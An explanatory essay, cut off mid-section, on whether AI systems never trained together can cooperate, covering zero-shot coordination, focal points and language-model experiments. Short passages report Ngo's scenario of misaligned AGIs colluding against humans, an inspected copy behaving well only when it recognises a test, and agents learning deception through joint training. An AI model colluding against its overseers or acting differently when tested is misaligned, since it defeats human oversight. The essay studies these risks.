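# Can AI systems that were never trained to interact cooperate by generalising from skills they already have?

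## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A company may run many copies of one artificial intelligence (AI) system, or connect systems from several makers, and have them divide a task and share their results. How well such a group works depends partly on what its members learned in training, which may have included no practice in working with other AI systems. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo discussed this case in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where he asked when a group of AI systems would act like a single agent with goals of its own. He took the members' training as one of the main factors. Members trained mainly to cooperate would be more likely to act as a single agent, while those trained in competition would be less united, because each would have learned to seek influence in ways that harmed the others. If they had no training in dealing with each other,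 cooperation would depend "entirely on their ability to generalise from their existing skills", that is, to apply what they learned in training to situations that training did not contain.

Ngo had in mind groups of artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems that can do a broad range of intellectual work about as well as people or better. *AGIs as collectives* (2020), an essay Ngo published a few months earlier, calls a system of many such AIs working together a *collective AGI*. Its members are much alike and may start out identical. Each is generally intelligent by itself and can fill several roles, unlike the services in a network of AI services, which are each trained for their own kind of task. Each member also learns as an individual, whereas the specialised parts of one large AI are trained together on a single objective. Any cooperation in a collective therefore arises because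 it suits the members' own incentives.

Copying a trained AGI is an obvious way to get a collective, because running many copies gets more work done. If the work produces new knowledge, putting the copies in contact also saves each from having to find out what another already knows. A developer who trains one system by itself and then runs a thousand copies has a collective whose members never interacted in training, even without planning to create one. Ngo adds that such a group could be hard to correct afterwards. When many agents produce one result, it is difficult to tell which of them deserves the credit, and if developers got their collective by copying, methods for training agents jointly may have lagged behind.

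Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also treat copies of one base agent as the extreme form of a closely coordinated collective in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what may follow human-level AI. They observe that specialisation in today's groups of agents is often superficial, with developers giving one general model different instructions, and that the gain often comes from doing many things at once. They consider it an open research question to what extent identical language models can achieve more together than separately.

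A *copy*, or instance, of a model is one of several running systems with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), each with its own context and memory. Two copies can therefore have different instructions, have read different files and remember different events. An *agent* is a model together with the software that lets it act, remember and use tools.

### Three meanings of "not trained to interact"

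The phrase "not trained to interact" can mean at least three things, and they set tests of very different difficulty.

In the mildest sense, "never trained to interact" means that a system has never trained with its present partner. This is already common. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cursor, a programming tool in which agents built on models from different companies write code together. Each model may have had plenty of practice with other AI systems but none with its current partners.

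In a stricter sense, "never trained to interact" means that the system has never trained with any other AI system. A chatbot would qualify if its developer trained it only to predict text and then to answer people's questions. It has practised with human users, and it receives another AI's message as text, like any other input.

In the strictest sense, "never trained to interact" means that nothing in training related to social behaviour. An example would be a program that learned to steer a simulated robot alone in an empty maze. It never had to ask for anything, wait for a turn, or work out what somebody else knew.

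Ngo says the members have not trained to interact "with each other", which fits the milder readings. But Ngo also says the case is hard to imagine because human brains are so well adapted to group life, and this makes most sense on the strictest reading.

Language models fail the strictest test. They are first trained to predict text, and they need so much of it that Genewein and colleagues list a shortage of new text as a possible limit on further growth. People wrote most of that text for other people. It includes arguments, contracts, minutes of meetings, and forum threads in which strangers track down a software fault together. To predict the next line of such a thread, a model has to learn something about how people ask, explain, agree and quarrel. Its "existing skills", in Ngo's phrase, therefore include a lot of second-hand knowledge about cooperation. They presumably include much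 less about working with an exact copy of oneself, because no human author has had to do that.

For language models, then, the open question is whether they have practised with other AI systems, and the answer may be changing. Hayler and colleagues note that companies may optimise a model to work well with instances of itself, for example when one instance hands parts of a job to others. A model trained this way could still meet unfamiliar partners, but it would no longer be a clear example of Ngo's case.

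### Shared or conflicting interests, with or without talk

"Cooperation" also covers several problems. In a *common-interest task*, all agents receive the same reward, so the only difficulty is to act compatibly. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a bicycle accident in a foreign park. Several strangers run to help. Someone should call an ambulance, someone should check the victim's breathing, and someone should look for a doctor, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training. Although everyone wants the same outcome, the help can still go wrong if two people run for the doctor and nobody calls the ambulance.

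In a *mixed-motive task*, each agent can gain at the others' expense, but all do better if they all cooperate. For example, two agents might share a computer while each runs a job for a different user. Each finishes sooner by taking more than its share of the processor, but if both do so, both jobs may stall. An agent in such a task can know exactly what cooperation requires and still not do it, so success at common-interest tasks is weak evidence about mixed-motive ones. Two copies of the same system can face either kind of task. They have a common interest when they work on one user's project, but not when they bargain over a price, one for the buyer and one for the seller.

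Whether the agents can talk also matters. Agents that exchange messages before they act can agree on who does what, if they understand the words the same way. In a mixed-motive task, they must also be able to trust each other's promises. Agents that can't talk have to guess each other's choices or infer them from behaviour. Stone and colleagues describe players in a pick-up soccer game who share no language and learn about each other only by watching and trying things out. A newcomer may deliberately kick with the left foot early on to show the others what that foot can do.

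### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple game to show why it is hard to act together without talking. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and receive a reward only if they choose the same one. When every lever gives a reward of 1.0, the players can only choose at random, so they match one time in ten and their expected reward is 0.1. In a second version of the game, one lever gives 0.9 and the other nine still give 1.0.

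The standard way to train agents for cooperative games is *self-play*, in which the agent practises with itself as partner. Suppose that early in training both players happen to favour the fourth lever. They receive a reward of 1.0 whenever they both choose it, so the training algorithm strengthens the habit, and soon they choose it every time. A second training run, started from different random numbers, may settle on the seventh lever in the same way. Each run has produced a *convention*, which is one of several equally good ways of acting together and works only if everyone follows it.

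*Cross-play* pairs policies that were produced independently, such as one player from each run. Each player has independently settled on one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1.0. Whichever lever the first player chose, the chance that the second chose the same one is 1/9, or about 0.11. The expected reward is also about 0.11, since a match gives 1.0. When Hu and colleagues ran the experiment with 30 random starting points, the self-play agents earned 1.0 with their training partners and failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

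*Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) explains that nine of the ten levers are symmetric, meaning they can be swapped in any way without changing the game. The rules therefore give two strangers no reason to choose the same one of the nine. The tenth lever stands out because it pays 0.9, so two players who both follow this reasoning will choose it, match every time and earn 0.9.

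| Pairing | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Two players from one self-play run, both on the same 1.0 lever | 1.0 |
| Two players from separate runs, each on some 1.0 lever | about 0.11 |
| Two players who both choose the 0.9 lever | 0.9 |
| One player on the 0.9 lever, the other on a 1.0 lever | 0 |

Self-play never leads to the safe choice, because two players who learn together can always reach 1.0, which is better than 0.9. The choice is also safe only if the partner is likely enough to make it too, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose the partner chooses the odd lever with probability *p* and otherwise picks at random among the other nine. Choosing the odd lever then earns 0.9*p* on average, and choosing one of the others earns (1 − *p*)/9, so the odd lever is better whenever *p* is above roughly 0.11. A player therefore needs only slight confidence that the partner will choose the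 odd lever, but has no grounds for even that if the partner was trained by self-play.

The gap between self-play and cross-play is the difference between an agent's score with its own training partner and its score with independently trained ones. It can be very large in richer games. Hu and colleagues measured it in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and share a limited supply of hints. Agents trained by one leading self-play method averaged 23.97 out of 25 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. The agents had invented private codes. In one pairing, an agent hinted at a colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, and the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second. The gap was smaller for another self-play agent, which the researchers picked for its good cross-play.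 It scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed.

Not every game has a safe option like the odd lever. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes a two-round version of the lever game, in which the players see each other's first choice before they make the second. If they match by luck in round one, both can repeat their choice or both can switch to the other lever. Either rule always works when both players follow it, but if one repeats and the other switches, they choose different levers and are penalised. Because the levers are symmetric, the players have no reason to prefer one rule.

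Repeating might seem obvious to a person. An option that stands out in this way, so that people or systems pick it without talking, is a *focal point*. Hu and colleagues exclude focal points that rest on names or shared background, because their levers have no labels that both players could recognise. Language models, however, receive the game as a description in words, and the wording may make one lever stand out. The one-in-nine figure applies when players have only the payoffs to go on, so it does not predict how language models will do.

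If a developer copies the agent that learned to choose the fourth lever, the copies will match each other every time, because the convention is stored in the weights they share. A language model that reads about the levers for the first time has no such stored convention, so each copy has to choose afresh, and its answer can vary between runs. A self-play score for a language model therefore doesn't carry the same guarantee as one for an agent trained on the game. Hayler and colleagues still call it self-play when two instances of one model receive the same prompt and take different roles, reasoning that companies may train models for this, but they warn that even such a pair may act incompatibly. When a model writes a complete strategy for all the players as a computer program, they use "self-play" for one program playing every role and "cross-play" for two programs written independently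 by the same model.

### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Two research fields deal with unfamiliar partners. The older is *ad hoc teamwork*, the study of how an agent can join a team of unknown partners without prior coordination. Bowling and McCracken (2005), in *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, studied it in robot soccer, where team members brought their own skills and strategies and nobody outside the team organised them. Five years later Stone and colleagues posed the problem as a challenge to AI researchers and proposed a test that replaces a random member of a competent team with the newcomer and measures how well the team does. Repeating the test with two newcomers over many tasks and teams shows which is the better team player. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists the field's usual assumptions, which are that there is no prior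 coordination, that the newcomer cannot control its teammates, and that the teammates behave collaboratively. The last assumption excludes most mixed-motive problems from the field.

*Zero-shot coordination* means succeeding with an unseen partner at the first meeting, without joint training. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) treats it as closely related to ad hoc teamwork, but Hu and colleagues point to two differences. Ad hoc teamwork usually leaves time to learn about the teammates during the task, whereas in pure zero-shot coordination the agent's policy is fixed before the meeting. An ad hoc agent must also cope with whatever teammates it finds, while in zero-shot coordination the partner has also prepared to work with strangers. Hu and colleagues imagine several companies that build self-driving cars separately and can agree in advance only on a general training method.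 They ask which method the companies should choose.

Ngo's case overlaps with both fields. Copies of one model have identical weights, so they share far more than a training method, but their developer may not have prepared them to work with strangers or with each other. Their problem resembles the lever game when they must choose once without communicating, and is closer to ad hoc teamwork when they work on a long task and can exchange messages. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends the older problem of ad hoc teamwork to language models that talk freely but have no shared training or agreed protocol. It asks whether they have learned to work in ad hoc teams without being trained to.

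## Three answers and the case for each

People who have written about groups of AI systems give three answers to Ngo's question. The first is that cooperation comes with general ability, so a system that reasons well enough can work with others even if it has never practised. The second is that cooperation is a separate skill, which developers have to train. The third is that the agents' own skill matters less than the roles, rules and shared records that somebody gives them. A person can combine these views, and Ngo's essays contain arguments for all three. The answers differ on what a developer should expect after copying a model a thousand times and connecting the copies.

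### Cooperation comes with general ability

Ngo came closest to the first answer in *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* (2021). He writes that practice in collaborating would help copies of an AGI, but that even without it "their general intelligence should allow them to learn to work together". If they have to learn, they might cooperate badly at first. A group that works on a problem for months could waste its first day on misunderstandings and still do well, whereas a test of zero-shot coordination measures only the first meeting.

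For language models, much of the case rests on their training text. The lever game is hard because the levers have no names and no history, but most real tasks have both. Two programmers who have never met will both look for instructions in a file called README. Language models are trained on the same manuals, so two of them may share thousands of conventions that neither had to invent. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, conclude that progress in general-purpose models was enough to overcome problems with unseen partners that researchers had expected to require new algorithms. They concede that shared knowledge from pretraining, the text-prediction stage, may have helped, but reply that people who coordinate with strangers also draw on a shared understanding of what actions mean.

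That reply is good enough for a developer, since shared training text still helps agents cooperate. But its help is limited because people sometimes use two conventions for the same task. Mathematicians name a cell of a matrix by its row first and a point on a graph by its horizontal position first. An agent that follows one convention can easily meet a partner that follows the other.

When custom gives no answer, an agent has to work out what its partner will do. On the first view, *partner modelling*, or reasoning about what another agent knows, expects and will do, is ordinary reasoning applied to a colleague. Suppose one copy of a model has read a contract and another has read only the emails about it. The first copy can infer that the second may not know about a deadline in the contract, and can mention it. It needs no social instinct to do this, only the understanding that its partner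 may not know what it hasn't read.

Conversation makes cooperation even easier, because agents that talk can repair their mistakes. In the lever game, one wrong guess loses the reward. By contrast, two agents in conversation that count the rows of a table from opposite ends will probably contradict each other at some point, and a single question can then settle which row is first. The misunderstanding takes a few extra messages to clear up, but they can still finish the task.

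Copies of the same agent should find it easiest to cooperate. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo expects such copies to understand each other very well and largely share goals. If they do, a developer might predict how far the group will pursue goals of its own by examining only the original agent.

Wei Dai, who writes about the long-term risks of AI, applied this idea to the size of companies in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). Dai argues that companies stop growing at some size because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Many of these costs arise because people want different things. Employees look after their own careers, so employers pay to monitor them. Sellers hide defects, so buyers won't pay a fair price even for sound goods. A company whose workers were all AGIs aligned with its chief executive would avoid almost all such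 costs and could grow much larger. Dai notes that copies of one AGI that all served one person would be enough, and that they would not need goals that anyone could write down as a formula.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), where he imagines a firm in which copies of one AI replace the middle managers, review the code and answer customers' messages. The copies would send each other their internal representations, the numbers a model computes with, instead of sentences. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", but is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

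These arguments about copies conflate sharing values with being able to coordinate. Dai's argument covers only the costs that come from differing values, as Dai makes clear. The strangers at the bicycle accident all wanted the same thing and could still fail to call an ambulance. Two perfectly loyal copies can fail in the same way if neither knows what the other has read or is about to do. Patel's firm avoids this with a channel that carries internal states, but a developer would have to build that channel. Another model's internal states would also be a new kind of input for a model that never received them in training, so the firm is a doubtful example of cooperation from existing skills.

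"Sharing goals" is ambiguous too. Two people who both want the last seat on a train have the same goal in one sense, but their goals conflict. Ngo observes that an agent can frame its goals in terms of any concept it has, including concepts that refer to its own thinking. So two copies with identical weights that each want to "finish the job I was given" have different goals if they were given different jobs. Ngo's claim that copies share goals is most plausible when the goals concern the world at large, such as curing a disease, and least plausible when each copy works for a different user.

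#### Promises between digital minds

When interests conflict, each side also needs a reason to believe the other's promises. Ngo discusses this in a footnote about AGIs whose goals differ from people's. As long as humans and well-behaved AGIs hold most of the power, these AGIs have an incentive to work together against them. Whether they can do so will depend on the coordination mechanisms they can design. Ngo writes that, at first sight, intelligence increases the ability to coordinate. Digital minds may also have *commitment devices* that people lack. A commitment device makes a promise believable, for instance by penalising whoever breaks it. An AGI could send a potential ally a copy of itself, which the ally could test in invented situations to see whether it keeps its promises.

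Ngo has two doubts about this. AGIs would be less able to use some human ways of showing sincerity, such as putting oneself in physical danger. As minds become more intelligent, their ability to lie may also improve faster than their ability to detect lies. An inspected copy might also recognise the invented situations as tests and behave well only in them.

The device also does little for copies of one model, since each already has the other's weights. A copy would need to share its own instructions and memories instead, which the user it is bargaining for may have good reasons to keep secret. And inspection doesn't help two agents choose among the deals that would leave both better off, so they could trust each other completely and still fail to agree on a price.

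#### Ability without the habit

The best objection to the first answer as a whole is that models may not use the skills they have. A model may be able to work out, if asked, what its partner doesn't know, and still never do so during a task. A commenter on *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety* suspected that people underestimate how hard it is to get even otherwise highly competent agents to get along.

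A defender of the first answer can reply that a good reasoner will notice when a joint effort is going badly and look for the cause. That works for visible mistakes, but others go unnoticed. For example, one agent may call a file "final" because it has stopped editing it, while another takes the word to mean that somebody has checked it. Both carry on because nothing prompts them to ask. To catch such mistakes, agents need *grounding*, which means checking that both sides mean the same thing by the words, symbols and coordinates they use. They have to do this before anything has gone wrong, so it helps if they already check by habit.

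### Cooperation has to be trained

The second answer starts from humans, who seem to have this habit by nature. Ngo says that interaction with other people was a key feature of the evolution of human intelligence. Competition kept supplying problems of about the right difficulty, because each generation's rivals were about as strong as it was. Language arose because cooperation was useful, and sharing ideas let skills and knowledge build up. The psychologist Michael Tomasello puts even more weight on cooperation, arguing that people differ from other apes above all in "shared intentionality", the capacity to take on a goal with others and to know that the goal is joint.

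If this is right, people are poor evidence for the first answer. Intelligence and cooperation evolved together in our species, so we can't assume that intelligence explains why humans cooperate with strangers, and we can't tell from humans what intelligence would do without that history.

Ngo contrasts GPT-3, an early language model whose developers trained it directly to produce language, with humans, whom evolution selected only for reproductive success and who developed language because it helped with that. A language model thus has the main product of human cooperation without having gone through the process. On the first answer, the product is enough, because people wrote down how they cooperate. On the second, the record is missing something. Meeting minutes, for example, record what people said but rarely a speaker's glance to check that the others had followed, or someone's decision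 to mention something that everybody might already have known.

#### Relatedness without selection

Animals often make sacrifices for close relatives, which might seem to be a special reason for optimism about cooperation between copies. A comment on Ngo's 2021 essay quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane on when a gene for such behaviour would spread. In his example, a rare gene makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning. If the child is the carrier's brother or sister, it has a one-half chance of carrying the gene too, so ten rescues save five copies of the gene on average and lose one. For a nephew, the ratio is 2.5 to one. For a first cousin's child, it falls below one, and natural selection works against the gene.

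Copies of a model have all their weights in common, so Haldane's sum would give ten to one for them. But the sum explains which genes spread over many generations in which relatives did or didn't rescue each other. A model that trained alone has no such history. No process has selected its copies for helping relatives, so the sum is not a reason to expect them to be more loyal to each other than siblings are.

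#### Does the argument about agency carry over?

Ngo makes a similar argument about *agency*, the capacity to pursue one's own goals. He breaks it down into six traits, including planning, awareness of being part of the world, and sensitivity to distant consequences. He thinks training has to develop these traits, and that even in a highly intelligent system they "won't arise without selection". One piece of evidence is Moravec's paradox, the observation that mental skills people find most complex are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. Scientific research may therefore be easier to build into a machine than goals and desires, which lie deeper in human nature. Ngo suggests that understanding the world and changing it seem inseparable to us only because evolution selected our ancestors for changing it.

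Much of this still applies if we replace agency with cooperation. People effortlessly keep track of what a companion has noticed, and by Moravec's paradox this is a reason to suspect that the skill is hard to build into an AI system. A system might also understand cooperation very well without cooperating, just as Ngo can imagine a model that answers questions no human can answer and still has none of the traits of an agent.

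The parallel between agency and cooperation is weaker in two places. First, a model can learn to answer questions without needing agency, but it can't learn to predict dialogue without learning a good deal about how people cooperate. Second, an agent that already pursues a goal has a reason to cooperate whenever it needs a partner's help. Cooperation might then follow from agency and understanding together, without being selected for separately. Ngo doesn't extend the argument to cooperation, and his starting presumption about intelligence and coordination suggests the opposite. The argument about agency therefore gives grounds to doubt that a model will have cooperative habits, such as volunteering information, but not that it knows what those habits are.

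#### What solo training rewards

A more direct argument for the second answer is based on what training rewards. Suppose a developer trains a model on programming problems and rewards it whenever its program passes a set of tests. Everything the model needs is in the problem or in files it can open. Asking what somebody else knows never raises its reward, and neither does spelling out its assumptions for a reader. If the developer later splits the files between two copies of the model, neither copy will have learned to treat its files as incomplete.

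Chatbots get practice with people, but Davidson and colleagues point out in *The Collaboration Gap* that research on collaboration with language models has mostly focused on making the AI a helpful assistant to a human, and that nobody knows how much of this carries over to work between AIs. Humans typically lead such conversations, and they rephrase the question when an answer misses the point. When two assistants work together, each may follow the other's lead, and neither may catch such misunderstandings.

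Davidson and colleagues compare the missing skill to a specialist librarian's. Visitors' first questions rarely express what they need, so a good librarian finds out what they need before fetching a book. The researchers expect the skill to matter more as developers build smaller and more specialised agents, because specialists more often face problems outside their field and have to turn to others.

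Davidson and colleagues call collaboration a distinct axis of capability that current training captures poorly, because in experiments, models that could solve mazes alone did worse with a copy of themselves. They quote the computer scientist Barbara Grosz, who argued in 1996 that developers have to build a system for collaboration from the beginning and can't add the ability afterwards. Chirra and colleagues cite *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research programme by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, for the view that robust cooperation with new partners is a central challenge, but they conclude that general progress has done much to meet it.

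#### What joint training can teach

The most serious objection to the second answer is that training agents together can teach them the wrong thing. The Hanabi agents described earlier had plenty of practice with a partner, but they learned a private code that failed with everyone else. Joint training also has trouble assigning credit. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo gives the example of an agent whose clumsy first attempts at a new skill can disturb the others, which lowers the group's reward and teaches the agent to stop trying. He also thinks it plausible that competition with other people made humans good at deception and manipulation, and that AGIs could acquire the same traits by training together.

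A supporter of the second answer can reply that these are faults of particular methods. A developer could train an agent with many different partners, so that private codes don't work, and reward it for habits that help with any partner, such as stating which way it counts the rows. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the second answer harder to tell from the first. If the habits to train are few and general, a sentence in the instructions might work as well as training. A model that cooperates once somebody tells it to check its partner's assumptions already had the ability and lacked only the habit. But somebody still had to write that sentence, and on the third answer this outside contribution matters most.

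### Roles, rules and shared records do the work

Ngo observes in *AGIs as collectives* that the members of a group need structures and norms for working together, and that in a sense these norms are part of how the group solves problems. For example, the structure of a debate can make its claims easier or harder to judge. If each side must answer the other's last point before raising a new one, the debaters will find errors that neither would have looked for alone.

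Norms are also easy to change. A group of AGIs could redesign its norms to improve the flow of information, just as people can improve their procedures much more easily than their brains. But Ngo thinks the parts of a single mind fit together more tightly than the members of a group, because one process shaped them all. He expects that a person with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together.

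Human history supports the third answer at least as well as the second. Ngo notes that no single human was clever enough to take over the world from the chimpanzees. Millions of humans did it together, after cultural evolution had made the group far more intelligent than its members. Our brains have changed little over the last few thousand years, while the groups we cooperate in have grown from villages to states and international markets. Evolved social instincts may explain how a dozen people hunt together, but a tax office depends far more on written law, job descriptions and files.

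Participants in a market need to know little about each other. A baker who buys flour doesn't have to understand the farmer's plans or trust the farmer's character. If the harvest fails, the price of flour rises and the baker uses less, even without knowing why. This was central to the economist Friedrich Hayek's case for markets. He argued that prices let people act on knowledge scattered among strangers.

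Firms coordinate work inside the company through instructions instead of prices. Patel draws on Ronald Coase's theory that companies exist because arranging every piece of work on the open market would cost too much, and that they grow as organising work internally gets cheaper. For this reason, Patel expects AI firms to become much larger, but not to replace markets. Following the essayist Gwern Branwen, Patel argues that any internal plan needs an outside measure of success, such as profit and loss, or the firm will drift from what its customers want. So even in Patel's firm, where copies never misunderstand each other, the group needs an outside rule to stay on course.

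Teams of AI agents have their own versions of these institutions. The *scaffold* is the software and instructions around a model: its prompts, tools, memory and message channels. It may include an *orchestrator*, an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results. It may also include a shared list of who is doing what. An agent can then check the list to see whether a job is taken, instead of guessing what the other agents are thinking. Similarly, a rule that the first person to arrive calls the ambulance would save the strangers in the park from having to guess who will call.

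#### Law between agents with different goals

The third answer can also help when interests conflict, since people who want different things can live under the same law. The economist Robin Hanson applies this to a future in which robots are far more capable than people. He compares it to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mainly need neighbours who respect the law and their property. If the robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves, they have a reason to maintain it.

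Dai quotes this argument in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) to reject it. Dai suggests that AIs may be able to merge. Each has a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the AI values them, and two AIs could combine their formulas and become one agent that serves both. They would then not need laws to keep the peace.

That objection depends on what the AIs are like. Ngo doubts that utility functions are a useful way to think about an agent's goals, because almost any behaviour fits some utility function. A language model contains no obvious formula that a partner could add to its own. Dai also points out that an AI that lets a human shut it down or change it apparently couldn't merge with one that doesn't, because the merged agent can't both allow this and refuse it. AIs that stay under the control of different people would therefore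 still need something like contracts.

#### Who writes the rules, and who follows them?

The main objection to the third answer is that somebody must design the rules and the agents must follow them. Davidson and colleagues argue that the fixed protocols developers now use to connect agents face both difficulties. Nobody can define a protocol in advance for every situation agents will meet, and nobody could force even a complete one on agents that belong to different owners. They conclude that agents in the open world will have to work out how to communicate as they go.

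The problem of enforcing rules largely disappears when one company runs all the copies, because the company writes every copy's instructions. Foreseeing every situation the rules must cover is still difficult. Human firms have the same problem, and their employees make up for it with goodwill and common sense. When workers want to protest without going on strike, they sometimes "work to rule", doing only what the rulebook requires. The work then slows down, evidently because the rulebook was never enough on its own.

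A supporter of the third answer can reply that language models are well prepared for this. They may have had no practice with each other, but developers train them at length to follow instructions. In a discussion under *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo remarks that AIs will do well in such training only if they have a common-sense understanding of what people mean. An agent with that understanding can apply a rule sensibly to a case the rule's author didn't foresee. On this view, the agents in a well-run team cooperate by generalising from their skill at following instructions.

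The reply is persuasive for gaps in the rules but much less so for temptation, because an agent that gains by breaking a rule may understand it perfectly. Someone then has to watch for violations and respond to them, and if other agents do this, they have to cooperate. Ngo's idea that a group could redesign its own norms also requires cooperation, since the group has to agree on the new rules. So the third answer still requires agents to have some ability to cooperate. Its distinctive claim is that the rules matter more than this ability, so that even poor cooperators will do well together under good rules and good cooperators will do badly under bad ones.

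### Where the answers part

The three answers lead to different expectations on six points, each of which experiments can address.

Acting together without talking is one case where the three answers lead to different predictions. If general ability is enough, systems that have never communicated should often settle on the same convention, and more capable systems should do so more often. If cooperation needs its own training, they should settle on different conventions, as the self-play agents did with the levers. If the third answer is right, the result should depend mostly on whether anyone wrote the convention into the systems' instructions.

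The answers also differ on whether a copy makes a better partner. On Ngo's argument, a copy should be a better partner than an equally capable stranger. On the second answer, a copy could be a worse one, because copies also share bad habits. If both make the same unstated assumption, neither will question it. If cooperation comes from rules, it should make little difference whether an agent's partner is a copy.

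One test is to split the information needed for a task between two agents and compare their performance with that of a single agent that has all of it. If the first answer is right, the pair should do almost as well as the single agent, and the gap should shrink as models improve. If the second is right, the pair should do much worse, even with models that can easily do the task alone. If a short instruction to check each other's assumptions closes most of the gap, the models were already able to cooperate but did not do so by default.

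One argument for cooperation is that copies of an AI system share goals, but copies can also have different users, whose interests may conflict. If the shared goals influence the copies more than their users' instructions do, the copies should cooperate even when each could gain by cheating. If the instructions matter more, copies acting for rival users should compete about as hard as strangers would, unless something outside them deters cheating.

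Mutual understanding is hardest to maintain in large teams. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500, so a method that requires every agent to keep track of every other soon becomes unworkable. A shared list needs only one connection per agent. An experimenter can find out how much the rules contribute by varying the rules and the model one at a time.

The remaining point, what a model's training already included, affects how to interpret all the others. If a developer has already trained a model to work with copies of itself, the model's success in a team is evidence that such training works, but little evidence of what general ability would have achieved alone.

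## Can systems settle on the same convention without talking?

### How people match strangers

People can often match a stranger's choice without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling, who introduced focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked a group of students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not contact each other beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Any place and time would have worked if both people chose it, but the booth stood out to these students, and each could expect it to stand out to the others. Because a focal point depends on what people know, travellers who had never heard of the station would need a different one.

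Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested such puzzles in an experiment. One group of people answered open questions, such as "write down any positive number", however they liked. Another group answered the same questions while trying to give the same answer as an unknown partner. The most popular number was 7 in the first group and 1 in the second. Many people who want to match therefore look for an answer that a simple rule picks out, such as the number that comes first, instead of writing down their own favourite or guessing their partner's.

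*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies focal points in AI using two sets of games, called Amsterdam and Nottingham, from earlier experiments with people. It also reviews the two ways economists explain focal points. In cognitive hierarchy theory, each player guesses what the other would choose without much thought and matches it. In team reasoning, each player asks which rule would serve both best if both followed it. Language models that learned from similar text could coordinate in either way, because they may share the same unthinking preferences and may know the same rules, such as "take the first one". But a rule like that works only if both players put the options in the same order.

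Even among people, focal points work best when nobody prefers one option over another. In some experiments with two options, a difference of only two per cent between people's payoffs from each option was enough to make them match less often than if they had chosen at random. The games in the rest of this section avoid that problem because both players always receive the same reward.

### A signal without an agreed meaning

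Hayler and colleagues gave language models a set of small games, each built to isolate one difficulty of acting together. They tested two kinds of player. A *text agent* reads the rules, its role and the events so far, and replies with one move at a time. A *code agent* reads the rules once and writes a program that can play every role. The researchers told both kinds that they would be paired with independently developed partners and should aim for a high score with them.

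The game studied most closely is Cat and Dog. Alice sees an animal, which is a cat or a dog with equal probability. Bob's task is to name the animal from behind a wall. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, remove the wall at a loss of 5, or end the game. Bob can then guess or decline. The two share every gain and loss.

| Alice's move | Bob's move | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
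| Removes the wall | Names the animal, now in plain view | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Uses the light as a signal | Declines to guess | 0.5 |
| Ends the game | None | 1 |

The light could mean "cat" when on and "dog" when off, or the reverse. Either convention earns 10 if both players use it. If the players' conventions match with probability *p* and Bob guesses, signalling earns an average of 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. This exceeds the guaranteed 5 from removing the wall only when *p* is above 0.75. If Bob has no idea what the light means, he is right half the time and guessing earns zero on average, so he should take the 0.5 instead. Alice should expect this and remove the wall.

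Even if most models share a convention, two models may not agree often enough to make signalling worthwhile. Suppose 80% of models take a lit bulb to mean a cat and the rest take it to mean a dog. Two models drawn at random then agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and signalling earns only 3.6 on average.

When Hayler and colleagues paired text agents built on different models, the agents scored well below 5. In one failed game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other". It then chose "light on" for a cat, reasoning that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 called "light on" for a dog the natural convention, since a light is an active warning, and did not consider declining to guess in its reasoning.

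The researchers also asked each text agent for its move 100 times from the same position. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned on the light whichever animal was there, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Text agents are probably more prone to this mistake because they see one animal and pick one move, without having to say what they would do with the other animal. A code agent has to write down both cases, and its program almost always works when paired with itself.

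### Does a more capable model choose better?

In Cat and Dog, stronger models were not reliably better at recognising the danger, although they should be if cooperation comes with general ability. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, followed the safe strategy of removing the wall as Alice and declining to guess from a bare signal as Bob. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has roughly a trillion parameters, did much worse than Qwen3-14B.

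Longer reasoning had mixed effects too. With GPT-5 mini in both roles, the average score fell from 3.23 at low reasoning effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made such small models more likely to assume a shared convention that did not exist. More reasoning helped newer and larger models. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 0% of games at low effort and 74% at high effort, and Grok 4.5 did so in 26% and 49%. However, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall in only 11% of games even at high effort, while the older GPT-5.2 removed it in about 75%.

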